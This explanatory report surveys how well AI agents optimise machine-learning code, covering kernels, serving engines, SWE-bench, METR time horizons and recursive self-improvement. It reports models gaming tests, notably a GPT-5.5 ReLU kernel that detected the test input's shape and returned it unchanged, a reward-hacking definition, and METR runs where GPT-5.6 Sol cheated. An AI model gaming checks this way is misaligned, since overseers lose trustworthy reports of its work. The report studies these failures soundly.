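# Whether AI Will Soon Improve Machine-Learning Codebases Better Than People Can, and What That Means for Recursive Improvement

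## The code that AI models depend on, and what surpassing humans would mean

A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers write the software that finds these numbers during training and the software that applies them each time somebody sends the model a question. What AI costs and how quickly laboratories can test new ideas depend in good part on how well this code uses the chips it runs on. Language models now write code too, including this code. How close is AI to improving machine-learning software better than human engineers can, and if it did, would AI progress become self-reinforcing?

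Machine-learning codebases are the large programs people use to build, train and run models. They are part of a wider infrastructure, which *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) divides into seven stages: chip design, kernels, compilation, serving, cluster operation, data supply and power supply. The codebases discussed here sit between the chips and the products.

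### From the chip upwards

Most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that apply the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for its own chips, or in Triton, an open-source language that is closer to Python and leaves more of the detail to a compiler.

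Few researchers write kernels themselves. Most work in a framework, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX, where they describe a model as a series of operations on arrays of numbers called tensors. The framework finds a kernel for each operation. It also computes the gradients, which show how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly.

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so another layer of code spreads the work over many of them. Nvidia's Megatron-LM does this for training. Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang run finished models for many users at once. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. Libraries such as verl combine training and serving for this purpose.

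One step of reinforcement learning uses all of these layers. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu et al., 2024), the paper that introduced verl, describes three stages. The model in training writes responses to a batch of prompts, other models score the responses, and the training code uses the scores to update the parameters.

For the writing stage, verl passes the prompts to a serving engine. The model produces one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and every token depends on all the earlier ones, so the engine keeps intermediate results for the earlier tokens in GPU memory, in a store called the key-value cache. For the update, Megatron-LM gives different GPUs different portions of the batch (data parallelism), places successive parts of the network on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism) and splits single matrices across GPUs (tensor parallelism). PyTorch runs the operations on each GPU.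 *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (He, 2022) explains that even a plain addition, a + b, requires several steps before any arithmetic happens. Python looks up what the plus sign refers to. PyTorch then checks the type of the numbers, the device that holds them and whether the step needs gradients before it launches a kernel, which fetches the numbers from memory, adds them and writes the result back.

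After the update, the serving engine needs the new parameters, or the old model would generate the next batch of responses. This copying only moves data, but it can be slow. A model with 70 billion parameters requires moving 140 gigabytes at every step, and Sheng and colleagues cite copying times of up to 36.4% of the step when training and generation run on different devices. In their own tests, their rearrangement of the work raised throughput by between 1.53 and 20.57 times over rival systems, a range wide enough to justify caution about any single speed-up figure in this field.

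### Saving time without changing the answer

A GPU can often calculate much faster than it can fetch numbers to calculate with. On Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, a kernel has to perform about a hundred operations on each number it loads before arithmetic, and no longer memory, sets the pace. Hence a trick that He calls the most important optimisation in deep-learning compilers. Take the cosine of every number in an array x, and then the cosine of every result. Written as two operations, this runs as two kernels:

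1. The kernel for the inner cosine reads x from memory and writes the intermediate result back.
2. The kernel for the outer cosine reads that intermediate result and writes the answer.

That makes four trips to memory. A single fused kernel reads x, takes both cosines while the numbers are still on the processor, and writes the answer. It does the same mathematics with two trips to memory and takes about half the time.

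Triton's *Fused Softmax* tutorial applies the idea to softmax, a function that language models use constantly to turn a row of scores into probabilities. For a matrix with M rows and N columns, a naive PyTorch version moves 8MN + 4M numbers to and from memory. A fused kernel needs to move only 2MN, so it could be at most about four times as fast. The tutorial checks the new kernel against PyTorch's own on a 1,823 by 781 matrix, an irregular size that should expose errors at the edges. The answers agree within a small tolerance, which is the usual standard for "the same result" because even changing the order of additions can alter the last digits.

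The fused kernel runs about four times as fast as the naive version at most sizes. According to the tutorial's summary, it is also noticeably faster than the softmax that PyTorch's engineers had already tuned, but the printed measurements are mixed. With 8,192 columns, the fused kernel processes 1,428 gigabytes a second, compared with 1,151 for PyTorch's. With 256 columns it is slower, at 477 compared with 688. Whether code is "faster" therefore depends on the baseline and the inputs timed.

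Larger gains can come from reorganising a whole system. Before vLLM, serving engines reserved enough cache memory for the longest answer a request might produce. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that only 20.4% to 38.2% of the reserved cache held useful data. vLLM instead allocates memory in small blocks as an answer grows, as an operating system does for programs. This lets more requests fit on the chip at once, which raised throughput by a factor of two to four at the same delay to the user, without affecting the model's accuracy.

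In 2022, Horace He thought automated systems were "no match for human ingenuity" at finding fusions. PyTorch has since added a compiler, torch.compile, that finds many of them. The host who introduced He's talk *Building Machine Learning Systems for a Trillion Trillion Floating Point Operations* said it made models two to four times faster with one added line of code, though this was a compliment in an introduction, not a benchmark result. Both people and coding agents now work on what the compiler misses.

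### How a change gets in

The frameworks and engines above are open-source projects, and they all handle changes in roughly the same way. A contributor copies the code, edits it and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes with a description of their purpose. Automated tests run the altered program on known cases. Other engineers review the change, ask for corrections and argue about the design. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes and the duty to keep the project working, then merges or rejects it. vLLM's maintainers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026 alone, according to *InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026).

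Tests catch fewer problems than an outsider might expect. For Deng and colleagues, correct code must compute the right numbers and have the change's intended effect, so an optimisation must actually save memory, communication or time. Of the 15 performance improvements they examined, all of which maintainers had merged, 13 had no test of the intended saving. Reviewers presumably made up for some of the missing tests with their own measurements, but an agent that has only the tests to go by lacks this protection.

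A coding agent is a language model inside a harness, a program that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions. The model reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs the code or its tests, checks the output, and repeats these steps until the task looks finished or the budget runs out. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how such agents can also merge their own changes, with a person reviewing each step or hardly reviewing at all.

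Shen and colleagues formalize the loop as an optimization problem. The agent should find the change a that minimizes J(a), a quantity such as running time, provided that Feasible(a) is true, meaning that the change meets every requirement of correctness, security and service. The agent can make up to k attempts, a₁ to aₖ, and after each one it receives feedback fᵢ, such as a test result or a timing. This feedback only approximates J and Feasible, and its accuracy is limited by how much the tests cover.

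Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. An agent can do this by recognising the test cases, tampering with the timer or leaving out whatever the tests don't check. Training that rewards high scores can teach this behaviour even if nobody intends it.

One change to verl was meant to reduce the copying of parameters to the serving engine by sending only the entries that had changed since the last step. Deng and colleagues had an agent write deliberately wrong versions to probe the tests. One version sent 65,536 entries when only 655 had changed, but it passed the project's official tests because the right parameters still arrived and it failed only to reduce the copying.

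### Four abilities behind one word

A claim that AI "surpasses" human engineers at this work could refer to at least four abilities, and the answer may differ for each.

The narrowest way to surpass humans is to speed up code against a fixed measure. Somebody supplies a kernel or a training script, a check on its output and a timer, and the agent tries variants until the code runs faster. Feedback arrives in minutes or less, which suits a system that can make hundreds of attempts. Beating existing code on such a measure can be a smaller achievement than it appears. The fused softmax is for matrices whose rows fit in the GPU's small fast memory, whereas PyTorch's version accepts tensors of any shape, which a framework with millions of users needs.

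Implementing a specified change across a repository is a different job from working on a single kernel. For example, a maintainer might want a serving engine to support a new type of model. The request specifies what the software should do but not how, and the work involves many files whose authors relied on one another's assumptions, often without writing them down. Skill with single kernels may not carry over, because the hard part is knowing what else the change will affect.

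Maintainers also have to keep a codebase sound for years, which includes refusing features, deleting code, preserving the behaviour that other people's programs rely on, and remembering why some odd-looking line is there. No test suite directly measures how well they do this. A bad decision may pass every check at first and come to light a year later, when somebody tries to change the same code and cannot.

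The value of all that work depends on first deciding what to change. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, argues that much of AI research comes down to software engineering, and that models were already better coders than many human researchers. But it says the models "often fall down altogether" on interesting hypotheses and research agendas. The essay gives no measurements to support this observation, and newer models have since replaced the ones it describes. The distinction is still useful because a laboratory could automate nearly all of its programming and remain short of good ideas about what to program.

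Price also matters. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count research and development as automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". An agent that matches a good engineer but costs fifty times as much fails that standard. They also distinguish between being able to automate work and actually automating it, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that machines could do.

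### Good's argument and the loop

The idea that machines might compound their own abilities is much older than this software. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

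Good imagined a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, whereas the present question concerns only programming. AI could lead in programming and still trail in other activities on which progress also depends. The final step of Good's argument also has a gap, because being able to design a better machine does not determine how much better it will be or how long the next one will take. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process runs short of something that intelligence cannot supply.

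Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for Good's process, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to popularise it. AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. The word "self" is slightly misleading because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, no single program has to rewrite its own code. The loop can include agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for further gains.

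People mean different things by recursive improvement, which is partly why they disagree about whether it has already begun. Two researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, report that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI into better AI, Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a fully autonomous process, and Nathan Lambert reserves it for growth faster than exponential. By the loosest definition, recursive improvement has been under way for a long time. But most technologies help make their successors, so we can infer little from this about what comes next.

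The rate of progress depends on whether AI only helps to build AI or whether each round of improvement also speeds up the next. A laboratory might need ten weeks for each round of improvement to its models, then cut that to eight by adopting a coding agent. If later agents help only as much as the first, every round still takes eight weeks, and the gain happens once. If instead each round produces an agent that cuts the next round's time by a fifth, the rounds take 8 weeks, 6.4, 5.1 and so on. But if each improvement is also a quarter harder to find than the one before, the two effects cancel and every round takes ten weeks. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold for acceleration at the point where added research productivity just outweighs rising difficulty, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

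A high share of AI-written code is therefore weak evidence for the stronger loop, because AI can write much of the code without making the next round come sooner. The four abilities also differ in importance. Faster kernels allow more experiments on the same chips, but if people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, their time will limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the ways the feedback could weaken, noting that agents might lack what researchers call taste and so help with only some parts of research.

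## How fast AI has improved at general software engineering

The longest record of AI's improvement at programming is on ordinary software, because researchers tested it there well before anyone tried it on training frameworks or serving engines. Most of that record comes from two measures. SWE-bench measures the share of real bug reports that a model can resolve, and METR's time horizon estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Scores on both have risen so quickly that the original versions can no longer rank the best models.

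### Fixing bugs that engineers have already fixed

Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench in October 2023. They built each problem from a report that somebody had filed on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, and that the project's engineers had since dealt with. A test runs in four steps:

1. The researchers' software restores the project's repository, its complete set of files, to the state just before the engineers' fix.
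2. The model receives the repository and the text of the report, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the files.
3. The software applies the patch and runs the project's own tests, including those that the engineers wrote for their fix and that the model has not seen.
4. The patch counts as a solution if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

No one has to invent the problems in SWE-bench or mark the answers. Clark's *Automating AI Research* uses the benchmark as its first piece of evidence that AI has transformed programming. When SWE-bench launched, the best score was about 2%, by Anthropic's Claude 2. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

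These two scores come from different versions of the test. Claude 2 faced the original problems and wrote each patch in a single attempt from a selection of files, without running any code. Mythos Preview worked as a coding agent that could test and correct its patches. It was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 after software developers had screened them for fairness. The rise therefore came from better harnesses and cleaner problems as well as better models.

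The screening turned out to be insufficient. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and gave two reasons. The first was that in an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, it found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Suppose an engineer fixes a function that accepts impossible dates by adding a warning, and the test checks for the engineer's exact wording. A model that adds an equally good warning in other words fails. The second reason was that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. The reports and fixes are public, and a model trained on a fix may reproduce it without solving the problem.

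Flawed tests lower a model's score, while remembering the fixes raises it. The audit's 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, but a model that scores 93.9% fails only about 30. Mythos Preview must therefore have passed at least 50 or so problems whose tests reject some correct answers. It may have guessed the engineers' choices from the surrounding code or remembered them, and we can't tell which from the score. Clark attributes the missing few points to the noise in every benchmark and compares it with ImageNet, a well-known collection of images in which about 6% of the labels are wrong or ambiguous, but the audit suggests considerably more noise than that.

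OpenAI had recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whose problems require larger changes. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because its own audit had found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. With that many broken tasks, a gap of a few points between two models may reflect only how the faults happened to affect each model's score.

Other fixed tests have become too easy just as fast. CORE-Bench, for example, measures whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. According to Clark, the best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, when one of its creators declared the benchmark solved. A passing score also doesn't guarantee that the code is good, since a project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test.

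### How METR measures a time horizon

Percentage scores become less useful as they near 100. Time horizons avoid this limit in principle because they measure tasks by how long people take to do them, and people can always find longer tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the later estimates and explains the method.

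METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do tasks from those fields as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times its quality checkers took.

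Each model then attempts every task six times inside a harness, and software scores the results. METR's staff look through the runs for reward hacking and re-score some of them. A statistical fit turns the successes and failures into a curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p(t) is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

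A model's 50% horizon can be much longer than its 80% horizon. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That gap is nearly elevenfold, compared with about fivefold for the models in METR's original paper. Putting both of Opus 4.5's horizons into the formula gives a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cut the model's odds of success by a third.

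The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the main weakness of current AI is unreliability, and that a chart with a 50% success threshold hides it. If we extend the curve for Opus 4.5 to 95% success, the horizon shrinks to about two minutes. That figure is a rough extrapolation, because METR has too few very short tasks to determine that end of the curve, and a handful of broken tasks would distort it. METR responds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same of horizons at higher reliability. This supports the trend, though an employer who needs code to work 99 times in 100 still has reason to care how long the horizon is at that reliability.

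The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies widely from one task to another. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

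### Doubling times

Lee (2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, as does Clark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's estimate for Mythos Preview. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's report on an update that METR published in November.

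| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.7 months. Published doubling times vary mainly because people measure from different starting dates. In its original paper, METR found a doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. After revising its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but warned that the trend is sensitive to the mix of tasks. In early March it corrected an error in its curve fitting. Anthropic estimates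 roughly four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

These differences in doubling time compound over a year. The horizon grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. AI laboratories expanded reinforcement learning quickly because they started from a small base, but further rapid growth is harder once it takes up a sizeable part of their spending on computing. METR's November figures gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also tenfold growth a year, so they did not yet show a slowdown.

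METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found faster improvement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) summarises the main finding, which is that progress on well-specified tests at Anthropic was "very roughly" twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check little of this finding.

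### Why the task set stopped working

To find where a model's success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks that are too hard for it. By early 2026 it was running out of the hard ones. Its January revision had raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated".

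Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the upper limit of its abilities. Lee points out that the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval for an early version of Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people as long as 16 hours, and METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours from that set as unreliable.

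*How to game the METR plot* noted that small numbers were also a problem in an earlier version of the task set. It had only 14 tasks in the range that decided the leading models' scores, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which are among the skills that laboratories deliberately train. The essay argues that fast progress on them may not carry over to work that nobody has trained the models to do, though it doesn't accuse the laboratories of training for the chart.

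Marcus objects that models have become too capable for the tasks only at the 50% success rate, and he is right that much room remained at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the range METR can measure.

Cheating makes the estimates more uncertain. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust. Counting those runs as failures lowers predicted success on long tasks, which gives a shorter 50% horizon than counting them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. With so few long tasks, re-scoring a handful of runs can change the estimate a good deal.

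METR responded to the shortage by adding tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the first results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are open-ended. The long tasks allowed METR to estimate GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week. The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

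### From twelve hours to a working month

How soon might an agent complete a task that takes a person a month? A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, that requires log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings. The date depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Horizon implied for September 2026 | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 60 hours | January 2027 |
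| 4 months | 40 hours | May 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 hours | April 2028 |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra roughly matches the four-month trend in the middle column. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because "about a work week" is rounded and METR obtained it with a different set of tasks. The figure does count against the seven-month trend, which would put Astra at only three working days.

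The starting point is as uncertain as the rate. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, then even with four-month doublings models would not reach month-long tasks until October 2027. If it was 66 hours, models reached them in July 2026 at the same rate. The date is later if models must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. If the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, four-month doublings would bring it to a working month in early 2028.

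All these dates depend on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. But METR notes that the early part of a curve that later flattens also looks exponential. Laboratories have sustained the growth partly by spending more on computing every year, so the extrapolation also depends on spending continuing to rise or something else making up for the shortfall.

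It also treats a month-long task as a longer version of a day-long one. METR counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a thousand-hour task. Much of an engineer's month can be split this way. A maintainer may review fifty unrelated pull requests, and an agent with a horizon of a few hours could take over many of them. Other months go into a single redesign in which every decision affects the next, the goal changes halfway through, and colleagues have to agree. An agent needs a long horizon for that kind of work, and METR's tasks leave out much of what makes it hard.

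### Cleaner than a live codebase

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score, so that the comparison between people and agents is fair. The people it times have never seen the code before, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the project might need much less time.

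Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks these conditions are so artificial that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He quotes the original paper's list of differences from real work. Software scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to coordinate with anyone and seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. All four differences matter for a project like vLLM, where many people make thousands of changes to the same files and the whole purpose of the work is often to save memory and time.

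Witkin overstates the case, since an unrealistic test can still measure real improvement. But METR's own follow-up work supports the concern about realism. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original study, and their results dropped substantially when METR's researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

Recent data from OpenAI and Google suggest how far agents' performance on real work falls short of estimates on METR's scale. Naam, a technology writer, used the companies' published figures on agents' success at their staff's real tasks to calculate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates on METR's scale for the same level of reliability are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

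Some of this gap arises because the two scales compare AI with different people. Naam reports that an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whom METR times. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, the messiness of the work would explain the remaining factor of three or four. The comparison has a weakness, because the long estimates are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability and nobody has measured those models directly on METR's tasks.

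Agents have also improved at real work, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Even so, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time was a few hours in October, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks.

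A test at the research organisation Epoch AI gave a similar result for general office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff had needed to do. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the layer that includes vLLM and SGLang.

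## Speeding up kernels and training code against a fixed measure

OpenAI's 25% success rate for inference and serving code covers many kinds of request. Agents do much better when they only have to speed up working code against a fixed measure. They have written kernels slightly faster than the best from Nvidia's engineers and made a small training program run 52 times as fast. The kernel result is more impressive because the engineers' versions left very little time to save.

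### One kernel, seven days

Kernels suit AI because each attempt can be checked automatically against the slower code it would replace, which serves as an exact specification. Clark, who thinks fully automated AI research is likely by the end of 2028, cautions that this easy checking makes kernels an unusually favourable case.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, tried this on attention, the operation that determines how much each token in a language model draws on the others. Experts have put more effort into attention code than into almost any other AI code. The researchers, who work at Nvidia, compared their agent's kernel with the one in cuDNN, Nvidia's closed-source library, and with FlashAttention-4, the leading open-source kernel. Engineers had spent months optimising both existing kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

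The agent was a general-purpose coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. It worked for seven days without human help, in rounds that went roughly like this:

1. The agent reads its earlier versions and their scores, consults chip manuals and existing kernels, and uses a profiler to find where the current version loses time.
2. It edits the CUDA code and compiles it.
3. A scoring program compares the output with a reference and measures the speed at several input sizes. A kernel that gives wrong answers scores zero, however fast it is.
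4. If the change fails or slows the kernel down, the agent looks for the cause and tries again. If the new version is correct and at least as fast as the best so far, the agent saves it and continues from there.

A supervising program intervened when the agent got stuck or kept repeating itself. Over the week, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions.

Its most valuable change, in version 20, removed a check from an attention kernel. The kernel works through its input in blocks and keeps track of the largest score so far. When it finds a larger one, it has to rescale the totals it has accumulated. Version 19 checked whether this was necessary and skipped the multiplication when it wasn't, but the check made groups of threads wait for one another on every block. Version 20 always multiplies, using a factor of 1 when the largest score hasn't changed. This adds arithmetic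 but reduces waiting, and throughput rose by 8.1% for attention in which every token can draw on every other. The gain was 1.6% for causal attention, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, as in models that generate text.

On causal attention, the final kernel was 0.4% to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN with long inputs, but the difference with short inputs was within noise. The agent then adapted the kernel to a related form of attention in only half an hour, and the adapted version was also faster than both.

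This is good evidence that an agent can surpass leading experts at a task they care about, although the margin is small and the task is narrow. The tests covered only the forward calculation, in one number format and at a few input sizes, and the agent tuned its kernel on the same sizes that the researchers used for the final comparison. The agent's seven days also can't be compared directly with the engineers' months, because the agent could read FlashAttention-4's source code and start from what its designers had learned.

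### From KernelBench to the limits of the chip

In early 2025 AI was far below this level. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) tested whether language models could write faster replacements for 250 pieces of PyTorch code. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a kernel might fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete model architectures. The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which a model writes a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch's code. At p = 1, the kernel only has to be correct and faster.

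Even the best models managed this on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. On Level 2, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 36% of tasks and GPT-4o on 5%. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed, and many that ran gave wrong answers. When the researchers gave R1 its error messages and timings and let it revise its work, its score rose from 12% to 43% on Level 1 and from 36% to 72% on Level 2.

By 2026, agents were close to the top score on Level 2 as originally measured. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that beat ordinary PyTorch on at least 95% of its tasks. The paper's own system did so on 97% of them on an A100 chip, with an arithmetic mean speed-up of 22-fold. The geometric mean, which a few extreme results affect much less, was only 2.7-fold.

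*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these results hold up in a fairer comparison, with two changes. First, the baseline uses TF32, a PyTorch setting that slightly reduces the precision of matrix multiplications so that they can run on the chip's fastest circuits. Practitioners can turn it on with one line of code, and if the baseline left it off, a generated kernel could get credit for a large speed-up just by turning it on. Second, hidden tests check the kernels on larger, smaller and negative inputs.

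Under the usual rules, kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Under the stricter rules they averaged 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and none of the seven models averaged faster than PyTorch on any level. The TF32 setting caused most of the drop on Level 2, cutting GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67 to 0.88. The hidden tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. More than a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also needed more memory than the code they replaced, which can make a kernel unusable in practice.

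These models had to write each kernel without running it. They had five attempts at each task, with no error messages or timings between attempts, and Zhang and colleagues counted the fastest correct one. The test therefore shows how much models know about kernels, not what agents can do with a week and a profiler. Together with the results of Chen and colleagues, it suggests that much of the agents' skill comes from repeatedly measuring and revising their code.

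Nvidia has proposed measuring kernels against the chip itself, so that a weak baseline cannot inflate the result. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest time in which a B200 chip could possibly do each one:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic speed, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

SOL stands for "speed of light". In one of their examples the chip needs at least 0.06 milliseconds for the arithmetic. Moving the 126 megabytes of data at the chip's full 8 terabytes a second would take about 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel's score then depends on its own time T_k and the time T_b of a baseline:

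S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 closes half the gap and scores 0.67.

The solutions from Nvidia's optimising agent had a median score of 0.732, equivalent to closing 63% of the gap. Lin and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speed-up over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch's and still take more than ten times the minimum time the hardware allows.

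*ForgeKernel* (2026) reports a newer record from its own submission, which solved all 26 problems in a set with a score of 0.815, equivalent to closing 77% of the gap. It also reports first place on three leaderboards for Huawei's Ascend chips at the end of October. Leaderboards like these mostly rank automated systems against one another, so first place doesn't establish a lead over human experts.

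### False speed-ups

Some of the largest gains in this field have been false. GPT-5.5 produced a ReLU kernel that seemed to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch's. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone, but this kernel checked for the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. Its answers were right because KernelBench's test input happened to contain no negative numbers. According to Zhang and colleagues, shortcuts that depend on specific test values affected 11.6% of problems.

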